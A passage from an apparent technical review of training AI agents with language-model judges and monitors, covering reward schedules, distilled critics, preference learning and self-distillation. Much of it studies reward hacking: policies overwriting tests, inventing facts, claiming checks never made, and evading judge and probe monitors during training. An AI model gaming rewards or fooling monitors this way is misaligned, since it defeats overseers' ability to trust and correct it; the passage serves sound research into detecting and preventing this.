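| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |

An unresolved verdict earns −1. These numbers determine when a check is worth its cost. Suppose the judge would be correct with probability p from the screenshots alone and with probability q after probing. Its expected rewards are

without the probe: p − 0.7(1 − p) = 1.7p − 0.7

with the probe: 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3

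so probing pays only if q > 1.7p − 0.4. If p is 0.7, the probe must raise the judge's accuracy above 0.79. If p exceeds about 0.82, even a perfect probe isn't worth using. The schedule therefore saves computation by teaching the judge to accept a substantial risk of error, and an agent could exploit this by learning to end its runs on a convincing screen.

After training, the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with OSWorld's rules on 82.0 per cent of verdicts, up from 73.7 per cent. It also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on, from 73.5 to 77.5 per cent on mobile tasks and from 61.5 to 62.8 per cent on web tasks. It averaged 74.1 per cent across the three benchmarks, compared with 68.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 as an untrained judge. On OSWorld alone, GPT-5.4 nearly matched it at 81.9 per cent.

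Wang and colleagues used the judge's final verdict as a pass-or-fail reward for a small computer-use agent. They trained the agent on 206 single-application tasks and held out 74 multi-application tasks. The table gives the share of tasks the agent solved at least once in four attempts.

| Reward | All 280 tasks | 74 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (agent before training) | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| VeriCUA with an untrained judge | 45.7% | 20.3% |
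| VeriCUA with the trained judge | 47.1% | 23.0% |

The trained judge's advantage over the untrained one is four tasks out of 280, two of them held out, which is weak evidence that training the judge produces a better agent. The experiment also didn't include an agent trained on OSWorld's rules, so it doesn't show whether VeriCUA can match them as a reward.

During training, the judge tried to use the probe for only 4.3 per cent of verdicts, so nearly all the rewards were based on the action history and screenshots. It disagreed with the rules on 18.6 per cent of runs. False rejections account for at most 4.6 percentage points of that and unresolved verdicts for 0.4, so the judge wrongly accepted at least 13.6 per cent of all runs, as measured by the rules.

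### Valid alternatives and missing rules

The case for rewarding the procedure is strongest when an agent can reach a correct result by luck. Elkoussy and Perez give the example of a clinical triage agent that skips a required check for contraindications. Its recommendation may suit this patient, but skipping the check could harm the next one.

A rule can also penalize an agent for working differently. Before any training or enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4 per cent of the AgentLTL benchmark correctly but satisfied only 15.3 per cent of the rules on overall sequence. Many of these departures may have been harmless, because every tool returns the same output for the same input, so the order of independent calls can't affect the answer. They were still departures from instructions, since the prompts prescribed a procedure.

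Elkoussy and Perez also used the rules during runs to block calls that violated them. The agent received a warning and could override the block by repeating the call. Gemma-4-31B had lacked a working method, and its accuracy rose from 50.8 to 91.1 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro already had one, and its accuracy fell to 71.1 per cent even though its compliance rose from 0.735 to 0.823. Training on the same rules might also lower a strong agent's accuracy, but they trained only a weak model.

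Rules also miss whatever their author leaves out. Suppose the refund agent follows the correct procedure but also opens three other customers' orders. This breaks none of the six refund rules, so compliance stays at 1. The closeness term would lower the reward, but it would penalize three harmless calls just as much. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that their layers don't cover privacy, timing or resource use, and that a mistake in a rule would carry over into training.

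Much of the problem comes from deriving the rules from a single reference trace, which turns every incidental feature of that trace into a requirement. The logic allows much looser rules, such as one requiring only that the agent make no refund until a check on that order has come back positive. An honest agent that checks twice would satisfy this rule, and traces B and C would violate it. Another rule could compare the purchase date in the check with the one in the order record. *MENTOR* (2026) derives its temporal rules from a written procedures manual, but enforces them while the agent runs instead of training on them.

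If the reward is a weighted average, an agent can make up for skipping an essential check by satisfying many minor rules. The developer can prevent this by setting the whole reward to zero whenever that check is missing.

Learned judges can recognize valid routes that nobody listed, but SeekJudge and VeriCUA mainly assess whether the agent achieved the result. VeriCUA judges the final state. Wan and colleagues' own benchmark labels a step as an error only if it harms the result or a later step relies on its faulty output. When the order happens to be eligible, skipping the check doesn't harm the result or produce faulty output that a later step relies on, so a judge that follows this standard would find no error in trace B.

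## Experiments on distilling a judge's verdicts and critiques

A developer can collect a judge's judgements and distil them into another model, so that the judge does not have to score every attempt during training. Klissarov and colleagues did this in *Motif* (2023) for NetHack, a dungeon game drawn in text characters. They showed a language model pairs of captions from the game, such as a message about killing a monster, and asked which event was better for the player. They trained a separate reward model on the answers and used its scores to train an agent by reinforcement learning. The language model never played the game. An agent trained only on the distilled reward reached a higher game score than one trained directly on the score.

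The captions came from the game, so the agent could not earn reward by writing a false one. In one task, however, it learned to change what the game displayed. The agent had to find a character called the Oracle, and Klissarov and colleagues combined the distilled reward with the task's own success signal. The agent learned to eat something hallucinogenic, which made monsters look like random characters. When a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, the task's check counted this as success. The agent therefore exploited the environment's program, not the language model's preferences, although it did so only when the researchers combined the two rewards.

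*Motif* used one of four routes by which a judge's output can reach a policy's weights.

| Route | What the judge supplies | How the policy learns |
|---|---|---|
| Small reward model | Labels for training a cheaper judge | It earns reward from the cheaper judge. |
| Selected traces | A choice of which traces to keep | It imitates the kept traces. |
| Preference pairs | The better and the worse of two outputs | It makes the better output more likely relative to the worse one. |
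| Self-distillation | A written critique | It imitates a copy of itself that has read the critique. |

### Small judges trained on a larger judge's labels

To train a reward model r on preferences, *Motif* minimizes

−log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

where σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. For pass-or-fail labels, the usual loss is the one Choudhury used to predict Q-values, with the label in place of the Q-value.

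Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a small judge for OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. They divided 38,241 conversations with users into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's announcement that it had finished. They knew how much of the agent's code had survived into the final merged version for only 4 per cent of segments, so they had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, label every segment for 24 features, such as insufficient testing, misunderstood intent and user frustration. A critic with 4 billion parameters then learned to predict o3's labels and, where available, the outcome. It takes about 1 second per segment, compared with 17 for o3.

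The table compares critics by two measures. AUC is the chance that a critic scores a random success above a random failure, where success means that real code survived. The last column gives the success rate when the critic chose among eight attempts at each programming task. This rate is for the 148 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, on which some attempts succeeded and others failed.

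| Critic's training data | AUC on real outcomes | Success of chosen attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark traces only | 0.45 | 45.6% |
| Real traces added, outcome labels only | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Real traces added, outcomes and o3's labels | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| None (random choice) | 0.50 | 57.9% |

o3's labels helped, but the last critic is also the best of three versions. A version trained to predict the exact fraction of surviving code chose a successful attempt only 45.6 per cent of the time, worse than chance.

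The labels also made the critic's performance depend less on which model powered the agent. When choosing among four attempts, the critic trained on outcomes alone beat random choice by 7.0 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but fell 8.1 points below it for Claude Opus 4.5. The critic trained with o3's labels beat random choice for both, by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. This matters if the critic is used as a reward, because training changes the model that produces the traces.

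The critic is much better suited to ranking attempts than to giving a pass-or-fail reward. On real segments, it had a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.87. Since about 54 per cent of those segments counted as successes, the critic must have accepted about two-thirds of the failures. For the SWE-bench runs, the share of failures accepted is about nine in ten.

AgentTune, a software library from the company Lexsi Labs, offers a training judge that needs even less compute. In *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), its developers recommend keeping large judges for evaluation, because calling one for every attempt adds a lot of delay for what they consider a small gain in signal. For training, they suggest a compact text classifier that scores the prompt and the completion. Unlike Sauron, the evidence-gathering judge described earlier,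 the classifier has no tools for searching a log or inspecting a database.

Lyngkhoi and colleagues do not test that trade-off in their main training example, a legal search agent rewarded for correct answers, coverage of the evidence and efficient searching. They also acknowledge a defect in the classifier's code, which returns zero whenever an error occurs. If four attempts deserve a score of 1 and the classifier crashes on one of them, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58. The policy would learn to avoid whatever made the classifier crash, even if the work was good.

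AgentTune also has a rule that caps a large judge's score at 0.2 if the agent's answer shares no vocabulary with the retrieved text. This would catch an answer on an unrelated subject. But a false statement about a contract can share nearly all its words with the contract, so the rule cannot establish that the text supports the answer.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for checking robots, found a similar trade-off. Cheaper and more frequent verdicts tended to be less informative about whether the robot had done its task. The survey also says that how much is lost by replacing human verdicts with a learned judge depends on how much the judge's training data differs from the data it later scores. The OpenHands critic trained only on benchmarks is an example, because its scores for real work were no better than chance.

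### Token rewards from a judge's gradients

A verdict on a whole answer does not show which words led to it. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, recover some of that information from inside the judge, without training another reward model. Their judge reads an answer and a criterion, then outputs "True" or "False". The method measures how a small change in the internal representation of each word, its embedding e, would change the log-probability of that verdict. Strictly, it does this for tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes:

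gₜ = gradient of log p(verdict) with respect to eₜ

bₜ = gₜ · eₜ

αₜ = exp(bₜ/T) / sum over all tokens k of exp(bₖ/T)

token reward = αₜ · reward for the whole answer

The temperature T sets how unevenly the method divides the reward over the answer. The total doesn't change, because the shares αₜ add up to 1. GRPO then credits each token with its own reward plus the rewards of later tokens.

Zhang and colleagues trained small models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a frozen copy of each model from before training as the judge. A larger model graded the results. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 32.2 to 44.5 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, while ordinary GRPO with one reward per answer reached 39.5. The advantage over GRPO was smaller on the other three datasets, at 1.9 to 2.8 points.

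In mathematics, the method scored 77.6 per cent on a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 76.0 for Cheng and colleagues' rule of taking the lowest step score and 71.6 for a *Math-Shepherd*-style process reward model. On AMC23, another mathematics competition, the lowest-score rule scored 70.0 per cent and the method 65.0.

Zhang and colleagues name applying the method to agents as future work, but the method has a weakness in that setting. The gradient identifies the words that influenced the judge, whether or not they are true. In refund trace C, for example, the agent claims an eligibility check it never made. If a judge passes the trace because of that claim, the method could concentrate the reward on the false sentence. This is an inference from the formula, not a result from their experiments.

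### Imitating the traces a judge selects

The simplest way to use a verdict is to keep the good traces and fine-tune the policy on them. Lyngkhoi and colleagues write the objective as

−sum over tokens i of wᵢ · log π(yᵢ | q, earlier tokens)

where q is the task, yᵢ a token in the trace and wᵢ its weight. The loss falls as the policy π assigns higher probability to the recorded tokens. AgentTune's scheme gives a weight of 1 to the agent's reasoning and answers, 2 to its tool calls, and 0 to text returned by tools. It first discards traces with wrong answers, malformed calls or citations that the evidence doesn't support.

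Wang and colleagues tested whether their critic could select training segments. They fine-tuned copies of a 30-billion-parameter coding model on three sets of 3,673 real segments each, then evaluated each copy on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified.

| Training segments | Problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 233 | 46.6% |
| Chosen at random | 231 | 46.2% |
| Highest critic scores | 239 | 47.8% |
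| All of the agent's code survived | 252 | 50.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the critic provides a useful training signal. But selecting by the critic's estimate yielded only six more solved problems than the original model and eight more than random selection, and differences that small could easily be chance. Selecting by the code's recorded outcome did better, so that outcome was probably more informative here than the critic's estimate of it.

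The AgentTune experiments test which parts of a trace the student should imitate. A 9-billion-parameter search agent supplied the traces. Students trained on whole traces, including the retrieved documents, gave correct first answers to 41.0 per cent of questions about contracts and 49.5 per cent of questions in a second legal benchmark. When the loss excluded the retrieved documents, the figures rose to 45.8 and 55.4 per cent. Students trained on questions and answers with generated reasoning, but without tool use, reached 36.5 and 44.2 per cent.

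Excluding tool outputs should also protect grounding, because a student trained to reproduce a database's replies learns to write them itself. In the contract test, the student that imitated everything had higher recall but lower precision, 39.4 against 48.5 per cent. This would fit a student that guesses more freely, but Lyngkhoi and colleagues did not count invented tool results. Their comparison also varied only the training format, so it doesn't show what discarding bad traces contributed.

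### Training on preferences between steps

Imitation makes a good output more likely without using the bad ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both. For a context x, a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻, it minimizes

−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here π₀ is the policy before this stage of training, and β controls how closely training keeps the policy to π₀. In the refund task, a useful pair would start just after the order lookup. The preferred output would call the eligibility tool, and the rejected one would claim that the agent had already checked eligibility. Comparing outputs at this step isolates that difference better than comparing whole traces, which may also differ in length, tone and luck.

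In *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations*, Gao, Sheng and colleagues (2026) collected 57,239 such pairs for agents that plan and attend social events. At each decision, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote three candidate outputs, and a person chose one or wrote a better one. Because the judges were human, the experiment tests what step-level preferences can do, not how well a model can supply them.

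GPT-4o also ranked its own candidates, which gives some idea of how well it would have worked as the judge. The person chose GPT-4o's favourite 40 per cent of the time for actions, 35 per cent for dialogue and 31 per cent for plans. Random choices would have agreed about 33 per cent of the time. Distilling GPT-4o's preferences would have trained the agents on very different choices from the person's.

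Gao and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on the accepted outputs, then applied DPO to the pairs. Two language models scored the agents from 1 to 5 on ten new events. The table shows results averaged over the three trained models.

| Measure | Gain from imitation | Further change from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right place | +0.50 | +0.21 |
| Acting at the right time | +0.70 | −0.04 |
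| Fulfilling the role | +0.58 | +0.05 |
| Respecting constraints and available information | +0.74 | +0.01 |
| Quality of interaction | +0.52 | +0.08 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation, but not all of that gain is due to human judgement. The number of pairs implies about 28,000 decisions, and people wrote their own output in only 1,217 of them. In the other 96 per cent, the Llama model was imitating text by GPT-4o, a stronger model. The comparison has no control trained on randomly chosen candidates, so it can't separate the value of people's choices from the value of GPT-4o's writing. Still, the trained Llama model scored higher than GPT-4o on three of the five measures, which is hard to explain by imitation of GPT-4o alone.

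AgentTune can create preference pairs without human choices. It detects a failed run, has a model classify the cause and generate a correction, and checks the correction by replaying it. In a demonstration, it detected six runs stuck in loops and used them to build training examples for DPO. Accuracy then rose from 0.33 to 1.00 on six held-out cases. This small test shows that the software works from end to end, but it provides little evidence about whether the corrections would improve an agent in general.

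### Learning from a copy that has read the critique

A preference can tell a policy that one output was better without telling it why. In self-distillation, a copy of the policy receives extra information, such as a critique of the attempt, and acts as the teacher. The student attempts the task without that information. The teacher then assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in the student's own trace, and the student minimizes the divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

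sum over positions i, and over possible tokens v, of

π_T(v | hᵢ, z) · log[π_T(v | hᵢ, z) / π(v | hᵢ)]

Here π_T is the teacher, π the student, hᵢ everything the student had before position i, and z the critique or other hindsight. Suppose the refund agent has looked up an order and, to simplify, can write only "check" or "pay" next. The student gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The teacher has read the critique "You paid without checking eligibility" and gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence at this position is

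0.9 · log(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.6) = 0.55

and it reaches zero when the student also gives "check" a probability of 0.9. Unlike a single reward for the whole trace, this corrects the student at the point of the mistake.

*What and When to Distill* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested self-distillation on ALFWorld, the household text game, and WebShop, the simulated online shop. Self-distillation worked badly when used alone, with the environment's reply to each action as the hindsight. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 33.3 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and none of the WebShop tasks, down from 7.8 per cent on WebShop before training. GRPO reached 75.3 per cent on ALFWorld and 64.1 per cent on WebShop.

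Their own method, SERL, mainly uses the teacher to adjust the size of GRPO's updates. If A is the attempt's advantage, the adjusted advantage for a token is

A · [(1 − α) + α · w]

where α sets the teacher's influence. In a successful attempt, w is the teacher's probability for the token divided by the student's, and in a failed attempt it is the inverse. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the teacher gives it 0.22. With α at 0.5, an advantage of +1 becomes +1.05, and an advantage of −1 becomes about −0.95. The sign never changes, so the task reward still determines whether this part of the update encourages or discourages the token.

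SERL applies the adjustment only to executable actions, caps its size and reduces the teacher's influence as training proceeds. It also keeps a small direct divergence loss on actions, which can still pull the agent's actions toward the teacher's. SERL succeeded on 90.0 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 80.1 per cent of WebShop tasks, compared with 85.8 and 77.8 per cent for the best method without a teacher.

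In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the environment's replies with a judge's written diagnosis of the attempt. The judge was either Kimi-K2.6, a large model, or Qwen2.5-7B, the model they were training. In some runs, the judge also saw a successful attempt.

| Hindsight given to the teacher | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 75.3% | 64.1% |
| The environment's replies | 90.0% | 80.1% |
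| The environment's replies and a successful attempt | 90.4% | 81.3% |
| Kimi's diagnosis | 86.7% | 78.1% |
| Kimi's diagnosis, having seen a successful attempt | 89.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen's diagnosis | 76.4% | 69.2% |
| Qwen's diagnosis, having seen a successful attempt | 76.7% | 68.8% |

Kimi's critiques were clearly useful, but no more so than the environment's replies, which were already available. A judge's critique may be more useful on tasks where the environment's replies are less informative. More hindsight didn't always help. When Li and colleagues gave the teacher the replies, a successful attempt and the rest of the student's trace, success on ALFWorld fell to 76.1 per cent, about the same as with GRPO alone.

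Judge quality made a difference of 9 to 13 points here, whereas in *Grad2Reward*, replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter judge with much larger ones improved scores by at most 1.8 points. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues' judges assessed single answers against explicit criteria, while Li and colleagues' judges had to find the cause of a failure in a long trace. Li and colleagues also note that Qwen's context window was only 32,000 tokens, compared with Kimi's 256,000, so Qwen may have missed part of the WebShop traces. AgentTune's advice to keep large judges out of training therefore seems more reasonable for short answers than for agents.

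### How distillation can lose grounding

A critique can contain facts that were not available to the student. Suppose 80 per cent of refund orders are eligible, and the student is about to write to the customer without having checked. The teacher's context includes the eligibility result, so it gives a probability of 1 to "your order qualifies" when the order is eligible and to "your order does not qualify" when it is not. The student can't distinguish these cases, so its average divergence from the teacher is smallest when its probabilities equal the average of the teacher's, which are 0.8 for "qualifies" and 0.2 for "does not qualify". "I have not checked yet" gets a probability of zero, because the teacher always has the result and so never outputs that sentence.

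The student has learned to state guesses as facts, and those guesses will usually be right. This follows from the loss function, but the SERL experiments do not test it. Li and colleagues warn that a teacher can leak information the student does not have, but ALFWorld and WebShop score only whether the agent completed a task, so the results do not show whether it had grounds for what it wrote.

SERL restricts the teacher to actions, which keeps it from directly teaching false claims in the agent's reasoning. But an action can also contain a fact the student hasn't looked up. If the teacher was shown the purchase date that made an order eligible, it may raise the probability of that date in the student's tool call before the student has looked it up. The student could then learn to enter dates that usually qualify.

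The content of the critique should therefore matter. A student told "You had not checked eligibility" can act on that with the information it has, whereas "The order was eligible" gives it the result and makes the check seem unnecessary. Gao and colleagues avoided much of this problem by asking their annotators to judge each decision from the same goal, memories and observations the agent had. After training, the share of time the 14-billion-parameter model spent on misleading interactions fell from 8 to 2 per cent. This result fits the idea that judges without hindsight preserve grounding, but the experiment did not compare them with judges who had hindsight.

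A small judge can also lose grounding if it reads only the agent's closing messages. Suppose an event-grounded judge uses the logs to label 1,000 refund traces, of which 900 contain a real check, 90 contain neither a check nor a claim of one, and 10 contain only a false claim. A small judge trained on these labels could learn to pass every trace whose closing messages mention a check. It would agree with the original judge on 99 per cent of the traces but accept every false claim, because it cannot see the logs that the original judge used.

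The OpenHands critic has a milder form of this problem. When a user had replied to the finished work, o3 was given that reply before labelling features such as frustration. The critic is given only the segment before the reply, so it has to predict frustration that o3 could observe. The critic also cuts off the beginning of segments longer than 64,000 tokens. More than a tenth of segments are that long, and the cut can remove the user's original request.

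Giving the small judge the event log should help, since Sauron's accuracy fell sharply when its developers removed its access to the trace. But the small judge may not use the log, because the agent's own account may predict the label almost as well and be easier to learn. One could test this directly by distilling the same event-grounded judge into two small judges, one with the log and one without, and comparing how often each accepts traces in which the log contradicts the agent's account.

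## Experiments on policies that learn to satisfy the judge

A policy trained on a judge's scores can win more approval without doing better work. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GRPO to train two small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with another model's verdict as the only reward. The judge read each solution but did not have the correct answer. The table shows how the smaller model's results on 200 problems outside the training set changed over 150 training steps. This model has half a billion parameters.

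| Judge | Judge accepts, before | Judge accepts, after | Correct, before | Correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% | 58% | 33% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 88% | 33% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% | 91% | 33% | 25% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% | 94% | 33% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% | 100% | 33% | 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 62% | 100% | 33% | 2% |

As a control, Wang repeated the training with a program that rewarded correct answers. The smaller model still made no clear progress, so the judges did not cause its failure to improve. They did cause the declines, because the control run ended at 32 per cent without a similar decline. The larger model gained 5.4 points with the program's reward but made no detectable gain with any judge.

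Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less. Even so, the best judge went from accepting 16 per cent of the smaller model's wrong answers to accepting 47 per cent. Many accepted errors looked like ordinary solutions, including one in which only the final sum was wrong.

### Accurate monitors that failed during training

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used judges to penalize cheating rather than to reward success. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in three environments whose rewards had loopholes, and ran each experiment with ten random seeds.

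In the coding environment, the model earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, but it could overwrite the tests. In the medical environment, patients suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for matching a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a mistaken patient. In the third environment, it wrote short biographies and earned reward for both the number of facts and their accuracy, so it could increase its reward by inventing facts.

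Most of the experiments used the coding environment, with two kinds of monitor. One was a judge, Qwen3 235B, that read the response. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Wong and colleagues set both to flag about 5 per cent of honest responses in validation data, and deducted points from every flagged response.

Most runs learned to cheat even though both monitors were accurate before training. To find out why, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by flipping some of the true labels at random. Simulated monitors with 90 or 70 per cent accuracy were no more accurate than the real ones had been before training, but they suppressed cheating at least as well, and the resulting models solved at least as many problems.

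The judge's errors followed patterns, unlike those of the simulated monitors, which were random, so the policy could not learn to exploit them. The share of cheating responses with an explanation after the code was 5 per cent without a monitor and 29 per cent with the judge as monitor, and the judge was slightly less accurate on such responses. However, individual features correlated very weakly with the judge's errors, so no single feature explains most of the evasion.

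The model trained against the probe first learned forms of cheating that the probe had missed from the start. Later, its internal activations changed so that the probe gave the same text a lower score. The penalty was enough to cause this change, even though the model never had direct access to the probe.

### When an honest attempt pays

Wong and colleagues estimated the average reward from cheating and from an honest attempt under a random monitor with 90 per cent accuracy. Honest attempts solved the problem about 35 per cent of the time when cheating began to spread. Their figures follow if a flagged response loses 3 points:

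cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honesty therefore pays better. More generally, let d be the share of cheating responses that the monitor catches, f the share of honest responses it flags by mistake, and s the share of honest attempts that succeed. With these rewards, honesty pays better if

d − f > 1 − s

A monitor that flags 5 per cent of honest responses must catch more than 85 per cent of the cheating when s is 20 per cent, more than 70 per cent when s is 35 per cent, and more than 56 per cent when s is 49 per cent.

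A real monitor may meet this condition at first and fail it later, as the policy learns which kinds of cheating the monitor misses. In three of the runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent during training. By the same calculation, a random monitor with 70 per cent accuracy gives 1.4 for cheating and 0.65 for honesty, so it is too weak to make honesty the better strategy. It still did as well as the real monitors, which shows how much they had deteriorated.

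### Improved monitors

Four judges had similar accuracy on validation data before training, so that test did not show which would stay accurate. The more capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. The model solved 19.4 per cent of problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, compared with 12.7 per cent with Qwen3 235B. Reasoning before the verdict made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training but made GLM 5.1 less accurate.

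When penalties were small or infrequent, the model cheated openly and took the penalty. But when the penalty rose in proportion to the monitor's score and its weight was twice the reward for a correct answer, 40 per cent of runs ended with the model writing only incorrect responses. Wong and colleagues also tried screening, which drops flagged responses from training instead of penalizing them. This prevented the change in activations that fooled the probe, but the model could still learn any kinds of cheating the probe already missed.

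Even without a monitor, fewer runs learned to cheat when the problems were easier. All the unmonitored runs learned to cheat on problems that the model initially solved 20 per cent of the time, but only 60 per cent did when the initial success rate was 49 per cent.

Wong and colleagues then tested these lessons in the other two environments. They replaced some hard problems with easier ones and lowered the monitors' thresholds to flag more responses. They also used a more capable judge and, for the probe, screening instead of penalties.

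| Environment | Monitor | Effect of original design on cheating | Effect of improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

In medical chat, both improved designs reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe but did not fall with the judge. The biography probe did badly because it caught 68 per cent of the invented facts in its own training data but only about 30 per cent of those that emerged as the policy learned to cheat.

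These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew each loophole and could measure how often the model used it. A developer who didn't know the loophole would find it harder to tell whether lowering the threshold caught more cheating or only punished more honest work.

### Which flaw the policy finds first

A judge may have many flaws, and a policy can learn to exploit one only if it sometimes produces the kind of response that the judge wrongly accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined these two conditions in a measure called exposure:

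exposure = p × FPR

Here p is the share of the policy's responses that contain a given pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on those responses. Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per training step. One pattern appears in 2 per cent of them and the judge accepts it 60 per cent of the time, which yields 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. Another appears in 0.5 per cent and the judge accepts it 90 per cent of the time, which yields 1.2. Lyu and colleagues predicted that the policy would exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

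The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems for 300 steps, using a judge that compared the model's answers with the correct ones. They tracked 14 known patterns of empty answer, such as a bare claim to be correct. Before training, only 19 of the model's 174,760 responses contained one of these patterns, far too few for exploitation of the judge to begin.

Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning. Examples of each pattern replaced 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the fine-tuning data, and the team rotated these proportions across three starting models so that every pattern appeared at every proportion. Together, the patterns made up about a quarter of the data. Because the patterns were planted, the experiment can show which one comes to dominate once a policy produces several, but not how often an ordinary policy would start to exploit a judge.

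Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The table compares exposure with simpler predictors. The last column gives each predictor's AUC for separating exploited from unexploited patterns in 24 of the runs.

| Predictor | First exploited pattern ranked highest | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Policy's rate of producing the pattern alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
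| Judge's overall accuracy | – | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate alone separated exploited from unexploited patterns well, but exposure was much better at predicting which pattern came first. Overall accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance, with an AUC below 0.5, because exploitation was more common with the more accurate judges. On hard problems, the policy exploited one judge with 97.9 per cent accuracy in all three runs, but exploited the model from which that judge was built, with 93.3 per cent accuracy, in only one.

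The predictions also held with less artificial seeding. In six further runs, two patterns made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the fine-tuning data, and the one with higher exposure prevailed every time. In the main runs, doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began.

In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited before. The policy then exploited a different pattern, only 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the first.

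Exposure changes during training, so measuring it on the starting policy does not predict every later exploit. When most samples in a GRPO group use the same exploit, the group's average reward approaches the judge's acceptance rate for that exploit, and a different pattern can become more common only if the judge accepts it more often. In several runs, such a pattern later replaced the dominant exploit. A developer would therefore have to measure exposure again as training proceeds.

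### Why hard tasks invite exploitation

In the main runs, the policy exploited the judge only on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 pairs of experiments that differed only in the pool of problems. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

GRPO gives a success more weight when successes are rare. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses in a group, each accepted response gets an advantage of

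√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

The factor of 7/8 comes from a slightly different formula for the standard deviation from the one used earlier for the refund traces. An exploit has an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only accepted response, but only 0.72 if the judge also accepts four honest responses. In the first ten training steps, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted 19 to 23 per cent of responses to hard problems and 61 to 67 per cent of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as much influence on hard problems as on easy ones.

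Hard problems also make a mediocre exploit worth using. An exploit that the judge accepts 50 per cent of the time would do better than the average response on hard problems, so training would encourage it there, but it would do worse than average on easy problems, where training would discourage it. The two pools also drew on different sources of problems, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference, but Wong and colleagues' results with easier coding problems also suggest that difficulty matters.

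### Flaws that accompany good answers

Bare claims of correctness have nothing to do with good mathematics. Judges also favour features that are common in good answers, and a policy may find these sooner. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with an environment called CHERRL. One judge scores a response against a rubric, a list of criteria, and another adds a bonus if the response has a chosen feature:

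training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

Because CHERRL records the two parts separately, the researchers could see when the reward began to rise without the rubric score improving. They trained Qwen3-4B in eight settings, and hacking appeared in six. The table compares when hacking began with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses than in bad ones.

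| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Following instructions | A particular format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Medical advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Medical advice | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Medical advice | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | Step 68 |

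Within each task, hacking began sooner when the feature had a higher odds ratio. This fits the idea of exposure, in which training that rewards good responses also makes the features that accompany them more common, giving the policy more chances to collect the bonus. But there were only six such runs, each with a different combination of task and feature.

The bonuses hurt performance. On an instruction-following test, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bonus, and 23.7 to 27.3 after learning to exploit one. In the medical setting, training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. Two of the three models that learned to exploit a bonus finished slightly above 42.8, but the one that learned self-praise fell to 36.1.

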